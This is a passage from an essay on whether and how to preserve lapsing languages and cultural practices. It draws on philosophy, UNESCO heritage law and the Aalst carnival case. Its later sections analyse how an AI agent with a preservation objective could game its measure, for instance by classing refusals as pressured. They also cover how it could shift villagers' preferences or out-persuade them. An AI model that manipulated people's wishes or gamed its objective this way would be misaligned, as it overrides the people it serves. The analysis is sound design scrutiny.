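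The village is a harder test because the speakers no longer want the language. A language is still the particular valuable thing it was after its speakers tire of it, so Cohen can explain, as Ostler can't, why we might regret a lapse that leaves everyone content. It is less clear what anyone should do about the lapse. Cohen's bias toward existing value counts against breaking a statue, which lasts until something breaks it, but a language ends unless people keep producing new speakers, and parents who talk to a baby in the national language haven't destroyed anything. A gardener who stops watering does lose the garden as surely as one who digs it up, but keeping the language alive would take up much of the parents' daily life, and Cohen's bias alone doesn't show that they owe that effort.

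Valuing a language because of one's relation to it gives the grandmother a reason to continue, but not her indifferent son. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases its account on such ties. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and losing them hurts. This gives us a reason to prefer an object that someone is attached to over one that nobody is. It is a good reason for the agent to help the grandmother, but because it is really a reason to care about the people, it weakens as fewer of them care about the language and disappears if nobody does.

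Outsiders can be attached to a language too. Davis mentions a 21-year-old who had taught himself Selk'nam, an indigenous language of Chile, about forty years after its last native speaker died. No surviving community seems to identify with it. Davis asks whether the project deserves support or is merely quixotic. On Quigley's account, the young man's attachment is a reason to help him find recordings, but not a reason for anyone else to learn Selk'nam.

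Krishnan, quoted on the blog page *Reading Room*, says that people adopt and abandon languages partly by calculating what a language can do for them. Cohen's point about accepting things as given could count against parents who treat a language purely as a tool, but it counts at least as strongly against an agent that treats the parents' contentment as a problem to solve.

Cohen's bias isn't absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes in discussing the collection that contains his essay. He also declined to say how much it should weigh. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer about how far we should honor this truth when it conflicts with others. A philosopher can leave that open, but the designer of an agent can't. Suppose the villagers' present way of life is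 worth 10, the one they are moving toward is worth 12, and the agent favors what exists by a margin *m*. It will side with the old way of life when

10 + *m* > 12.

The agent accepts the change if *m* is 1 but not if *m* is 3. Cohen's argument doesn't specify *m*, so the designer would decide the village's case by choosing its value.

### Kymlicka on the existence and character of a culture

*Culture, Context and Equality* (Ashcroft, 2013) explains Will Kymlicka's view that choosing and revising a plan of life is an important part of living well. A person's culture supplies the options she chooses among and makes them meaningful to her. Becoming a healer, for example, is a real option only where people know what healers do and go to see them. Nobody chooses the culture she is born into, so Kymlicka thinks a fair state should give members of disadvantaged cultures special rights to correct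 for the disadvantage, though it needn't subsidize what they then choose. His argument doesn't rely on cultures being valuable in themselves.

Kymlicka distinguishes the existence of a culture, which he calls its structure, from its character at a given time. His example is Quebec, where the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s transformed people's values and institutions, yet the culture survived. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, quotes him as saying it is "right and proper" for a culture's character to change through its members' choices. Kymlicka thinks the situation is different if outsiders' choices endanger the culture's survival.

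On this view, many lapses are harmless. If the villagers give up the harvest rite but still have work, stories, friendships and ambitions that make sense to them, only the character of their culture has changed. An agent that wanted to protect their options would let them give up the rite.

An agent that cared only about autonomy would still have to worry about a general collapse. Suppose the old trades, ceremonies and stories all disappear within ten years, but employers in town won't hire villagers and the national school teaches their children badly. A girl can no longer learn to be a healer and has no realistic chance of becoming a nurse. No law restricts her, but her autonomy has suffered because she has very little to choose from. Ostler thinks something like this is common. People who give up their language to join a larger economy seldom get equal access to it for at least a generation,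 and the contempt they faced for their language shifts to their poverty, schooling or religion. The agent would then have good reason to help keep the old ways going, at least until the new ones were open to everyone.

Patten complains that Kymlicka says little about how to tell a culture's structure from its character. A culture can also disappear through its own members' choices. Patten takes an example from the ecologist John Terborgh about Misael, a Machiguenga man in the Peruvian Amazon legendary for his skill with a bow. Misael moved his family to the river town of Boca Manu because it had a better school, though few people there needed an archer and he had to take menial work. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture could vanish within a generation or two without any outsider choosing to end it.

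Patten therefore proposes a different test. A culture continues, however much its beliefs and customs change, as long as its members control how the next generation grows up, through things such as families, schools, work and media. It is lost when they give up that control or others take it from them. Quebec's culture continued by this test, because French-speaking Quebecers raised the generation that transformed it, and that generation raised the next.

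By this test, the villagers might continue their culture in the national language if they ran their own school and raised their children among themselves. They might also keep the old language but lose the culture if an artificial agent became their children's main teacher and companion. That loss isn't certain, because Patten would count a school as the villagers' own if enough of its pupils came from village families. But an agent that measured its success by how many children became fluent could take over much of their upbringing without detecting that it had interrupted the culture.

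### Waldron's reply

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), Jeremy Waldron argues that people don't need one intact culture to supply their options. He draws on the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self, which takes its materials from many places. A girl in a village might want to be a nurse because of a foreign television series, cook what her grandmother cooked, and follow a religion that missionaries brought by boat. She needs cultural materials to choose from, but it doesn't follow that they must come from a single culture, or that someone must keep that culture secure. Waldron also warns that real communities don't come "ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them often includes old hatreds of their neighbors.

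Kymlicka's answer to Waldron, in Patten's account, is that cultural materials mean something to people only when they belong to a shared vocabulary, embodied in practices and a shared language. Patten finds this unconvincing, because people with very little in common can still improvise a meaningful conversation. Ashcroft thinks Kymlicka has no good reply to Waldron, because he would have to either take an untenable position or move close to the communitarian view that our communities partly make us who we are. Appiah takes a similar side in *The Case for Contamination*, arguing that the proper objects of moral concern are individuals and not nations, tribes or peoples.

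Waldron's picture fits a person with a good education and a widely spoken language, who can choose among cultures. It is less true of a child who speaks the national language badly and attends a poor school, because she may not be able to use most of what she encounters. She needs a secure footing in one language, which could be the old one, or the national one if her school were better. If the wider society really admits the village's children, they can have a full range of options without the old language, whether Kymlicka or Waldron is right.

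### What outsiders may do with these reasons

Most of the reasons for keeping the language alive that don't depend on the villagers' wishes could be satisfied by other speakers. If thirty students in the capital learned the old language and spoke it every day, linguists could study it and its admirers could enjoy it. This might even satisfy Cohen's bias, provided that the students' language was still the same one. Appiah's island of paid strangers was a poor way to give French Canadians what they wanted, but it might suit someone who cared only that French survived. The villagers stand out because they already know the language and could keep it up with the least effort, but that doesn't normally create a duty to do so.

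In an emergency, being the only person able to help can create a duty to do so. If a passenger collapses on a plane, the only doctor aboard ought to help, although she never asked to be the only one. The last speakers of a language are in a slightly similar position, but the doctor gives up an hour and may save a life. Asking grandparents to spend a few afternoons recording their language is a request of roughly that size. It might be ungenerous to refuse without a reason, though they would still have the right to refuse. Asking parents to change how they talk at home for twenty years is a far larger request, and nobody's life depends on it.

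Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, comes closest to justifying a demand. He argues, against Waldron and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that it is permissible and even praiseworthy for people to preserve their culture simply so that it will continue. That alone doesn't justify a demand, but Jeffers adds that preservation can be obligatory as part of resistance to colonialism and racism. The contented village has no such history, so it would have no such obligation. The Totonac parents might, although it would place still more of the work on families who had already suffered from other people's contempt. Even then, an outside agent would be badly placed to enforce a duty to resist outsiders.

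An agent can still act on the value of a language with its own time and money. It could teach the students in the capital, keep the recordings playable and help any family that wanted lessons. It could also regard the lapse as a loss and tell the parents so if they asked. Davis ends his essay with a few conclusions he feels confident about, including that outsiders must not suppress a language, that linguists should preserve languages before they vanish, and that a community that wants to keep its language deserves encouragement. He says he has no idea about most of the rest. He does not conclude that anyone should resist speakers who want to stop.

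The agent may have a little more room to favor the old language when parents are indifferent rather than opposed. Suppose they don't mind which language it uses to help their children with homework. If the old language has even a little value of its own, that could be enough reason to choose it, since the parents would lose nothing. But they would have to know the agent's aim, because a mother who doesn't mind a few old words may well mind a plan to turn her son into a speaker. If the plan would work only as long as she didn't find out, the agent would be resisting her choice.

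## The right to continue and the right to refuse in heritage law

Governments already have a preservation objective that depends on consent. In October 2003, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage. "Intangible" heritage means living practices such as rituals, songs and crafts, rather than the monuments and sites that a 1972 treaty protects. More than 90 percent of UNESCO's member states have ratified the convention, according to *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), a UNESCO volume that also contains later ethical principles and measures of success. UNESCO wrote these texts for states and the people who work with them, so anything they imply for an AI is an inference.

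### Heritage as what a community recognizes

Article 2 defines intangible heritage as the practices, knowledge and skills that communities, groups "and, in some cases, individuals recognize as part of their cultural heritage". No expert has to certify that a practice is old, beautiful or rare. UNESCO's brochure *What is Intangible Cultural Heritage?* states that without the community's recognition, "nobody else can decide for them" that a practice is their heritage.

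The same article defines safeguarding as measures to ensure the heritage's viability, including documentation, teaching and revival. According to the brochure, the practice should remain an active part of life that people can hand on, so an archive alone isn't enough. Article 11 obliges each state to take the measures needed to safeguard the heritage in its territory.

Together these articles work much like an objective that treats consent as a condition of value. A practice counts only if its bearers recognize it, and the aim is then to keep it going. The definition also leaves out practices that conflict with human rights or with mutual respect among communities, so genital cutting would not qualify. It covers language only "as a vehicle" of intangible heritage, so the invented village's harvest rite would qualify more clearly than its dinner conversations.

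If the villagers stop regarding the harvest rite as their heritage, it no longer fits the convention's definition, and the state has nothing left to safeguard. The convention never describes such a case, but this follows from its wording. Nearly all the villagers would have to stop regarding the rite as theirs, because even a few families who still did would be a group with a heritage, whatever the elders had decided.

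People seldom give up a practice in this way, though. The villagers may well say that the rite is their heritage but that they don't intend to hold it again, as Totonac parents called their language part of their heritage while speaking Spanish to their children. The definition depends on whether people regard a practice as theirs, not on whether they want to continue it, so the state's duty would remain after they had stopped practising it.

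A community may also keep a practice but object to its being called heritage. The Alevis, a religious minority in Turkey, perform a ritual called the Semah, which is on one of UNESCO's lists. In her chapter of *Between Imagined Communities and Communities of Practice* (Adell, Bendix and colleagues, 2015), the anthropologist Chiara Bortolotto reports that Alevis told the researcher Bahar Aykan that the Semah was worship, not heritage, and that the government was using the label to absorb them into the Sunni majority. If most Alevis agree, the Semah shouldn't count as heritage under Article 2, even though they still perform it. But the state supplies the evidence that a community has consented, and Aykan's informants believed this had let the listing's promoters manipulate their views.

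A state can also try to change what people recognize as their heritage. Under Article 14, states are to promote recognition of heritage through information programs, aimed especially at the young, and through teaching within the communities concerned. Much of this is harmless, and a community that has heard only contempt for its customs may welcome it. But a state that taught the village's children to see the rite as their heritage would be creating the recognition that obliges it to safeguard the rite. An agent could do the same if its objective counts endorsement that it produced itself.

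### A right to continue, but not to stop

The convention's language on consent is weak. Under Article 15, states need only "endeavour" to ensure the widest possible participation of the people who keep up a practice, which Bortolotto considers a soft obligation. The committee of states that oversees the convention went further in 2015 and adopted twelve ethical principles in Windhoek, Namibia. These are aspirational, so a state that ignores them doesn't break the treaty.

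Principle 4 makes all interactions with the bearers of a practice depend on their "free, prior, sustained and informed consent". Free, prior and informed consent is a standard idea in this field, and means agreement given without coercion, before the action, and with knowledge of what it involves. The word "sustained" presumably adds that the agreement has to last, so a village that welcomed lessons in the spring could end them in the autumn. This would strictly limit the means an agent could use, because it could not treat the villagers' silence as consent.

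Under Principle 6, each community assesses the value of its own heritage, free from "external judgements of value or worth". This protects people from outsiders who think their customs are backward. Read literally, it also bars outsiders from judging a custom too precious to lose. An agent that gave continuity a worth of 10, regardless of the villagers' views, would be making an external judgment.

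Principle 12 calls on states and organizations to cooperate in safeguarding because it is "of general interest to humanity". It does not give humanity the right to overrule the bearers, and it adds that communities should never be alienated from their own heritage. It is still hard to see how the harvest rite could interest all of humanity if nobody outside the village may judge its worth. Perhaps outsiders can have an interest in the survival of living heritage in general without ranking particular practices.

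Principle 2 recognizes a right to continue the practices needed to keep heritage viable. None of the twelve principles mentions a right to stop. This may not matter, because many rights include the freedom not to use them. People who have a right to marry can stay single, for example. But some rights don't include that freedom, such as children's right to education, which comes with compulsory attendance. The drafters were probably thinking of people whose governments prevented them from practicing their customs, and not of people who no longer wanted to practice them.

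The villagers might need a right to stop dancing that they can assert against their own government, which has a duty to keep heritage viable and also runs the school. They don't need one against UNESCO, because the convention doesn't require them to dance. Principle 4 gives them some protection from the government, since they could refuse compulsory lessons. But a refusal limits what the government may do with them, and the government would still aim to keep the rite viable.

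### Continued practice as the measure of success

UNESCO's member states approved a framework in 2018 for measuring the convention's results. One of its long-term outcomes is that people continue to practice and transmit their heritage. The framework has 26 indicators, divided into 86 more specific factors. Several of these factors concern participation and consent, but none records whether a community has freely decided to end a practice.

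The nearest factor concerns keeping inventories up to date on how viable each practice is. If village elders ended a harvest rite after a year of open debate, an official could record that the rite was no longer viable, and she would record the same thing if it had ended because the police broke it up. Another factor counts financial incentives to practice and transmit heritage as progress. These incentives can help people who want to continue but can't afford to. They can also sustain a practice that nobody would otherwise choose.

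The framework assesses the work of states, not the behavior of villagers, and its overall aim is for communities to look after their own heritage. A sensible official would probably not treat the elders' decision as a failure. An agent that used the framework as its objective would lack that judgment, and would have reason to prevent the decision or get it reversed.

People who work with the convention already tend to treat a lack of interest as a danger. The Huachipaire of the Peruvian rainforest sing ritual songs called Eshuva for healing and in ceremonies. In 2011 a UNESCO committee meeting in Bali considered Peru's proposal to list the songs as heritage in need of urgent safeguarding. According to the nomination, only about 12 singers were still alive and the young were not interested in learning. Peru treated this lack of interest as part of the threat, though the young people may have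 thought it over and decided not to continue the practice.

Peru sent a wooden arrow, a symbol of the community's commitment, as evidence of its consent. Bortolotto describes two days of discussion in which the delegates disagreed about what "participation" and "consent" required. The singers had every right to ask for help finding pupils, but their agreement couldn't commit the young to becoming pupils. A good safeguarding plan would have to leave the young free to decline.

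Written evidence can be less reliable than an object such as an arrow. In the same volume, the anthropologist Nicolas Adell describes helping to write France's nomination of the *compagnonnage*, a tradition of training craftsmen through travel and initiation. According to the file, members of three organizations had given about 1,000 written responses. Adell saw only about forty, nearly all of them alike. Two of the organizations told him there were no others. The third had never completed the questionnaire, but its leader said an accident had destroyed all 250 of its responses. UNESCO listed the tradition in 2010. The main organizations did want the listing, so the file probably didn't misrepresent them, but it could have looked just as convincing if they hadn't wanted it.

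### The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples

The United Nations' 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples more strongly supports a right to stop. Article 3 recognizes that Indigenous peoples "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". Bortolotto sees the convention's definition of heritage as part of the same wider debate about self-determination. Article 8 gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to be forcibly assimilated or have their culture destroyed, and requires states to provide ways to prevent and redress both. Other articles protect the right to practice and revitalize traditions and to pass on languages.

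Article 8 protects peoples from "forced" assimilation. Canada's residential schools plainly fall under it, but a people that chooses to adopt a larger society's ways has not obviously suffered a violation. Article 3 supports this reading, since a people that could develop only along traditional lines wouldn't be developing freely. So there is a good case that the declaration lets a people give up a practice, although no article mentions such a right.

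The declaration doesn't define forced assimilation, so how far the protection reaches depends on what counts as force. If contempt at the clinic is enough, most language shifts would involve forced assimilation, including many that the speakers defend. If only threats and punishment count, the Totonac parents assimilated freely, which also seems wrong. The declaration also applies only to Indigenous peoples, and many of its rights belong to peoples as a whole, which leaves open what happens when members disagree.

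### The Aalst carnival

The best-known refusal in heritage law came from Aalst, a Belgian town whose carnival UNESCO had recognized in 2010. According to JTA's *Belgian parade that mocked Jews gives up its UNESCO endorsement* (2019), one float in the March 2019 parade carried large figures of grinning Jews clutching money, one with a rat on its shoulder. The float's makers said it commented on the rising cost of living. UNESCO condemned the float as racist and antisemitic, and a few officers of the convention's committee proposed that the next meeting discuss removing the carnival from the list.

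Many people in Aalst resented the pressure to change. At a meeting of carnival practitioners in September 2019, 58 percent of those present voted against staying on the list, according to legal scholar Sophie Starrenburg's *Refusal and Loss in Cultural Heritage Law* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024). The town then distanced itself from the listing in a letter to the Flemish culture department. UNESCO received the letter along with the Belgian government's request to remove the carnival. VRT NWS's *Aalst moves to take carnival off UNESCO intangible heritage list* reported that there seemed to be no procedure for voluntary removal.

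A few days later the committee, meeting in Bogotá, removed the carnival from the list. ICOMOS's *UNESCO ICH 2019 Report from Bogotá* notes that this was the first removal since the convention began.

Aalst refused the listing but kept its carnival. The mayor promised that the town would always be the capital of satire and would stand by its humorists. The people who voted to leave the list wanted to continue the carnival without outsiders telling them how, so they were using something like the right to continue. We can learn little from their vote about how heritage law would treat a community that wanted to end its carnival.

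The case is also weak evidence of a right to leave the list. The committee said it deleted the carnival for failing to meet the requirement of mutual respect, so the deletion was formally a sanction. Since the town and the committee wanted the same result, we can't tell whether the town's refusal would have been enough without the offensive float. A better test would be a community asking to remove a festival that had offended nobody.

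Starrenburg explains that communities can now request a removal themselves, but the convention's secretariat screens the request, the state concerned must verify it, and the committee decides. The only other removal she counts is also Belgian. Belga's *Belgian parade removed from UNESCO heritage list over racism complaints* reports that UNESCO dropped a parade of giants in Ath after complaints that one character was a racist stereotype of a Black person. Several African countries had pressed for the removal, so this too looks like a sanction.

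### Whose refusals count

Starrenburg argues that heritage law has "a problem with letting go". When she wrote in May 2024, the World Heritage List, which covers sites, had 1,199 entries, and its governing body had removed three. The lists of the 2003 convention had 693 entries, and their governing body had removed two. She thinks the system rests on accumulation, and that once officials have called something the heritage of humanity, they find it very hard to take that back.

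The number of removals does not seem to have changed since. Bizcommunity's *Unesco adds 25 new World Heritage Sites* gives a total of 1,273 sites after the 2026 session and mentions no deletion. There also appear to be no reports of further removals from the intangible lists, though a small deletion could easily be missed.

The small number of removals doesn't by itself show that the law ignores refusals, because most communities on the lists may be happy to be there. Starrenburg's comparison between places is more troubling, because nearly all the removals involved wealthy countries where a vocal majority felt comfortable rejecting outside claims to its heritage. By contrast, residents of Hampi in India, Petra in Jordan and Angkor in Cambodia have faced evictions because of heritage listings. When these residents disagree with officials about what makes a site valuable, the officials tend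 to see this as a mistake to correct through education, and removal from the list doesn't seem to be an option.

The comparison isn't exact. The sites fall under a separate treaty, and a government can preserve a temple without the people who live beside it, but a carnival can't be held without the townspeople. Some residents may also have wanted to keep their homes and not cared about the list. But her point about whose refusals people take seriously still matters for an agent. If it suspected pressure mainly in poor villages, it would discount refusals there and accept them from prosperous towns. Its suspicion might often be correct, but the poor villagers' refusals would still count for less.

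Starrenburg wants removal from the lists to become a legitimate choice for communities, which would give them a way to refuse recognition. Officials now see removal mainly as a threat to hold over states. She doesn't want to abolish the lists, which Indigenous communities have sometimes used to make reluctant states protect their culture, and she accepts that UNESCO should criticize racist displays. The elders who want to end the harvest rite would need more than removal, because taking the rite off a list wouldn't relieve the state of its duty to keep it viable.

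Loss may also be easier to accept if it can be part of how a culture renews itself. *Intangible Heritage and Erasure* (Alivizatou, 2011) examines UNESCO's approach to preservation in relation to erasure, which it describes as "the creative interplay of heritage destruction and renewal". It notes critics' concern that UNESCO's framework turns culture into a set of endangered and disappearing ways of life. The convention allows for change, since Article 2 describes heritage as something communities constantly recreate, and Principle 8 says that authenticity should not be an obstacle. But if a community ends one festival to make room for another, the convention can only treat the change as a loss and a separate gain.

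An agent that took erasure seriously would look at what the villagers did with the three weeks they used to spend on the harvest rite, which might be starting a football tournament or going to work. It would also have to ask who erased the rite, because Canada's residential schools also erased old practices, and their defenders thought something better would replace those practices.

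## What an artificial agent should do when a practice is lapsing

An artificial agent with a preservation objective has a conflict of interest when it judges whether a community gave up a rite freely, because its score depends on the answer. A human official making the same judgment will usually be paid the same whatever she concludes. The agent can also change the wishes it is supposed to obey, and it may itself make the practice harder to keep. Human preservers have versions of all these problems, but few of them are as persuasive as current AI systems or could stay in a community for sixty years.

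### The reward for finding pressure

Telling the agent that a refusal counts only if the villagers gave it freely can give the agent an incentive to class refusals as pressured. Suppose a campaign for the old language is worth 3 to the agent. It gains 3 whenever it classes a refusal as pressured, because it can then go ahead with the campaign, and nothing when it classes one as free.

The agent could collect this reward without lying if it kept looking for signs of pressure. Suppose it checks for ten signs, such as a rude nurse, a teacher's remark or an old school rule, and each has a 10 percent chance of turning up even in a village where everyone has chosen freely. If the signs are independent, the agent will find at least one in about 65 percent of such villages (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It could report every sign accurately and still wrongly conclude that most of the free villages it visited had been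 pressured.

The agent can also be biased toward letting a practice lapse. A government that wanted to save money by teaching in one language might reward the agent for finding that everyone was content, which would give the agent a reason to stop looking for objections too soon.

One remedy is to have someone other than the agent judge whether there was pressure. Another is to limit what the agent may do when it finds pressure. It could act on whoever is applying the pressure, but never overrule the people under pressure or campaign among them. The agent would then gain much less from a false finding. If it wrongly concluded that the clinic's staff mocked people for their accent, the staff would get some training in courtesy that they didn't need.

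### Wishes the agent can change

A separate judge doesn't help if the agent can change what the villagers want before anyone asks them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the standard model of an AI's task. The same action can be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another, and the AI's actions can move her between them, so the designer has to say which state's standards count.

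To apply this model to the village, suppose that each year the agent either campaigns for the old language or leaves people alone. Parents who are content to let the language go rate a year of campaigning at −5, and parents who want to keep it rate that year at 5. Both rate a year without the campaign at 0. One year of campaigning wins the contented parents over, but they drift back if it stops. The table gives the score for ten years of campaigning under different objectives.

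| Whose standards count | Score for ten years of campaigning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The parents' in each year, as they are that year | −5 + 9 × 5 = 40 | Campaigns |
| The parents' at the end | 10 × 5 = 50 | Campaigns |
| The parents' at the start | 10 × −5 = −50 | Leaves them alone |
| Those the parents would have had without the agent | 10 × −5 = −50 | Leaves them alone |

Judging each year by the wishes people have that year rewards the agent for creating wishes that are easier to satisfy, even though it seems respectful. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly have this objective, and that the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles judging by the wishes people have at the end.

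Using the parents' initial wishes protects them only because they started out content to let the language lapse. If they had wanted to keep it in the first year and lost interest in the fifth, an agent with the same objective would campaign until they wanted it again. The objective can also trap people who change their minds in the other direction. A mother who was content in the first year but wants lessons in the sixth would be asking for something her earlier self rated at −5. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

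An agent that judges by the wishes people would have had without it avoids locking them in, but it treats every other influence on them as natural. If staff at the clinic mock the old language, the parents' growing embarrassment is part of the baseline, and an agent that reduced it would be interfering. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline may be flawed and that using it means giving up on helping people improve on it.

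Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to allow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could be in. Ten years of campaigning fails this test because the contented parents would rate it at −50. A standing offer of lessons to anyone who asks would probably pass. However, the rule often permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives they compared either could reward unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

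Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps a little. If each year is judged by that year's wishes, a campaign in the village loses 5 over one year, breaks even over two and gains from the third year on. An agent with a one-year contract would leave the parents alone, while one planning for the sixty years the language has left would campaign. But an agent with a short horizon can overlook the later harm from its influence. If it were judged on this term's attendance, it might give out prizes for coming to lessons, even if children then learned to see the language as something people had to bribe them to speak.

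A designer also can't tell good influence from bad from the arithmetic alone. The numbers would be the same for an agent that frightened parents with invented stories and one that corrected their belief that two languages confuse a baby. Carroll and colleagues make this point by changing the story around one of their examples but not its mathematics, which makes influence that had seemed sinister look desirable. A designer therefore has to judge how the agent changes people's minds as well as how much.

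### Other targets than preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned to people's preferences. People's wishes change when they learn, reflect, deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and sometimes their wishes simply drift. If learning were the only cause, an AI could aim at what a person would want with better information. But a villager who has adapted to contempt, or whose interests have drifted, may be no better or worse informed than before, so her preferences don't show whether the AI should serve her earlier wishes or her later ones.

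Tan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, on terms the people concerned have negotiated. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It recognizes that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed one, and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets the person's values change through exploration or reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

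An agent with a preservation objective can't give neutral advice about whether to keep a practice, because its objective favors keeping it. A mother who asks it whether to raise her son in two languages would be taking advice from an interested party. The designer could reduce this conflict of interest by having one system do the preservation work and another help families with homework, health questions and letters, and by telling the community which system is which.

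A later proposal, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), separates legitimate changes of mind, such as those that follow careful deliberation, from changes an AI should perhaps ignore. It concludes that a designer must know what caused the change. For the village, this means recording what the agent told each family, so that someone can later check whether a mother changed her mind after talking to her sister or after forty messages from the agent.

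*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far a system shifts a person's preferences, whatever the cause. The shift in each step must stay below a limit δ, and the sum of the shifts must stay below a budget *B*. For example, the agent might be allowed to raise a parent's probability of wanting lessons by at most 0.02 a month and 0.1 in total. The total matters for an agent that stays for decades, since small monthly pushes could otherwise add up to a complete change of mind. But a mother who learns that lessons won't harm her son's Spanish or English may reasonably change her mind in an afternoon, and the cap would count this as a violation. The cap suits persuasion better than correcting a plain mistake, so someone still has to tell the two apart.

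### An assistant that holds people to their past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends the question from one person to a population. In its mathematical model, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. People's values move toward those of their neighbors, toward whatever suits their circumstances, and toward the assistant's estimate. The assistant updates its estimate as they change, but with a delay, so it pulls them back toward values they used to hold.

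A simple case shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed *v* and everyone faces the same ones. Let *w* be how quickly people learn from their circumstances, α the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ the speed at which it updates its picture. For everything to move at speed *v*, the assistant's picture must trail the user's values by *v*/λ, and the model's rules then imply that those values trail the circumstances by

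(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI should adapt as people's values change, because an assistant with a fixed attachment to old values can lock them in. They base this on analysis and simulation, not data from real users. In their model, if *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, people without an assistant trail by 0.1. An assistant with influence 0.2 increases the gap to 0.5 if it updates slowly (λ = 0.05), but only to 0.14 if it updates faster (λ = 0.5).

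An agent that took the grandparents' values to be the village's values would be an extreme case, with λ close to 0. It could hold the parents to a way of life that no longer suited them and sincerely describe this as respect for their culture.

However, the model is a poor guide when a community is under pressure. It assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, and it scores people by how closely they match those values. If the circumstances include a school that punishes the old language, parents who give up the language will score better than those who resist. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical prescription and that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity, but an agent that used their score as its goal would help the villagers adapt to the punishment.

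### How persuasive current systems are

These models matter more if AI systems are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

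The AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. In another experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a children's charity.

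The same rates probably wouldn't apply in the village, but if they did, the agent would persuade about 20 of 42 reluctant families with one conversation each, compared with 10 to 14 for a human persuader. Speaking a second language to a child takes years of effort, far more than agreeing with a policy on a screen, and if Mufwene is right about the economy, people won't keep a language they have no use for, whatever the agent says. But the agent could have many conversations with each family, and it would know them far better than a stranger in an experiment does.

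The way the AI persuaded people makes it harder to separate informing from persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed it to rely on providing information. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it. Ladefoged would let an outsider present the facts as long as the outsider didn't try to persuade speakers. But an agent that only presented well-chosen facts at full speed might be more persuasive than any linguist who openly campaigned.

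The result also suggests a practical way to limit the agent's influence. The agent could write short messages at a human pace, or give its facts to a local nurse or teacher to explain in her own words. This would bring its influence closer to the kind villagers already know how to resist, though it wouldn't make the agent neutral.

### AI as a source of pressure

An agent may also contribute to the lapse it is meant to prevent. AI systems learn from recorded language, and small languages have little of it. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (Koc, 2025) describes models that struggle with complex grammar, varied spelling and heavy borrowing, and that produce plausible but wrong sentences in unfamiliar languages. A child who gets excellent homework help in the national language and unreliable help in the old one may conclude that the national language is the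 one worth using.

Better tools are possible. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand, built a speech recognizer that transcribes te reo Māori with 92 percent accuracy. Koc reports that this is better than similar attempts by large international companies, and suggests that other systems might get 20 percent or more of words wrong. If errors are independent, a system with 92 percent accuracy gets a ten-word sentence entirely right about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for a system with 80 percent accuracy. The Māori case is also favorable because the language has a strong revival movement, whereas the village's language has 400 people and no archive.

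No study appears to have measured whether AI makes parents more likely to give up a small language, and the effect could go either way. A reliable AI translator at the clinic would let grandparents speak their own language to a doctor, which would remove one reason to give it up. But suppose the village's children spend hours a day talking to an assistant that works well only in the national language, and this lowers the old language's value to a family, when every other child speaks it, from 10 to 8. With the effort still at 6, the share of families needed to sustain the language would rise from 60 to 75 percent. If 35 of the 50 families had been teaching it, each would go from gaining 1 to losing 0.4, and they would begin to stop. Nobody would have mocked or misled them, and an agent looking for pressure might not think to examine the assistant.

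*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more general reason to expect this. Once AI systems create, select and pass on much of culture, the practices that spread will tend to be those that AI can easily understand and transmit. As more of public life runs through these systems, staying outside them becomes a disadvantage. The paper compares the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but the cultures themselves remain marginal within modern states. The village could similarly have beautiful recordings and a popular channel of harvest songs, but no influence over the systems its children talk to all day.

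AI could also weaken the villagers' power to end a practice. So far, people have been able to end a dance by refusing to dance it. If machines can perform the harvest rite, teach it to visitors and compose new songs for it, the rite can continue after the villagers give it up. An agent could then describe the rite as thriving when the only people who had ever cared about it had decided to let it go. An agent that treated culture as a collection of facts could easily make this mistake. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, complain that work on fitting AI to cultures treats culture this way, although it is something people continuously enact.

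### What developers' principles say

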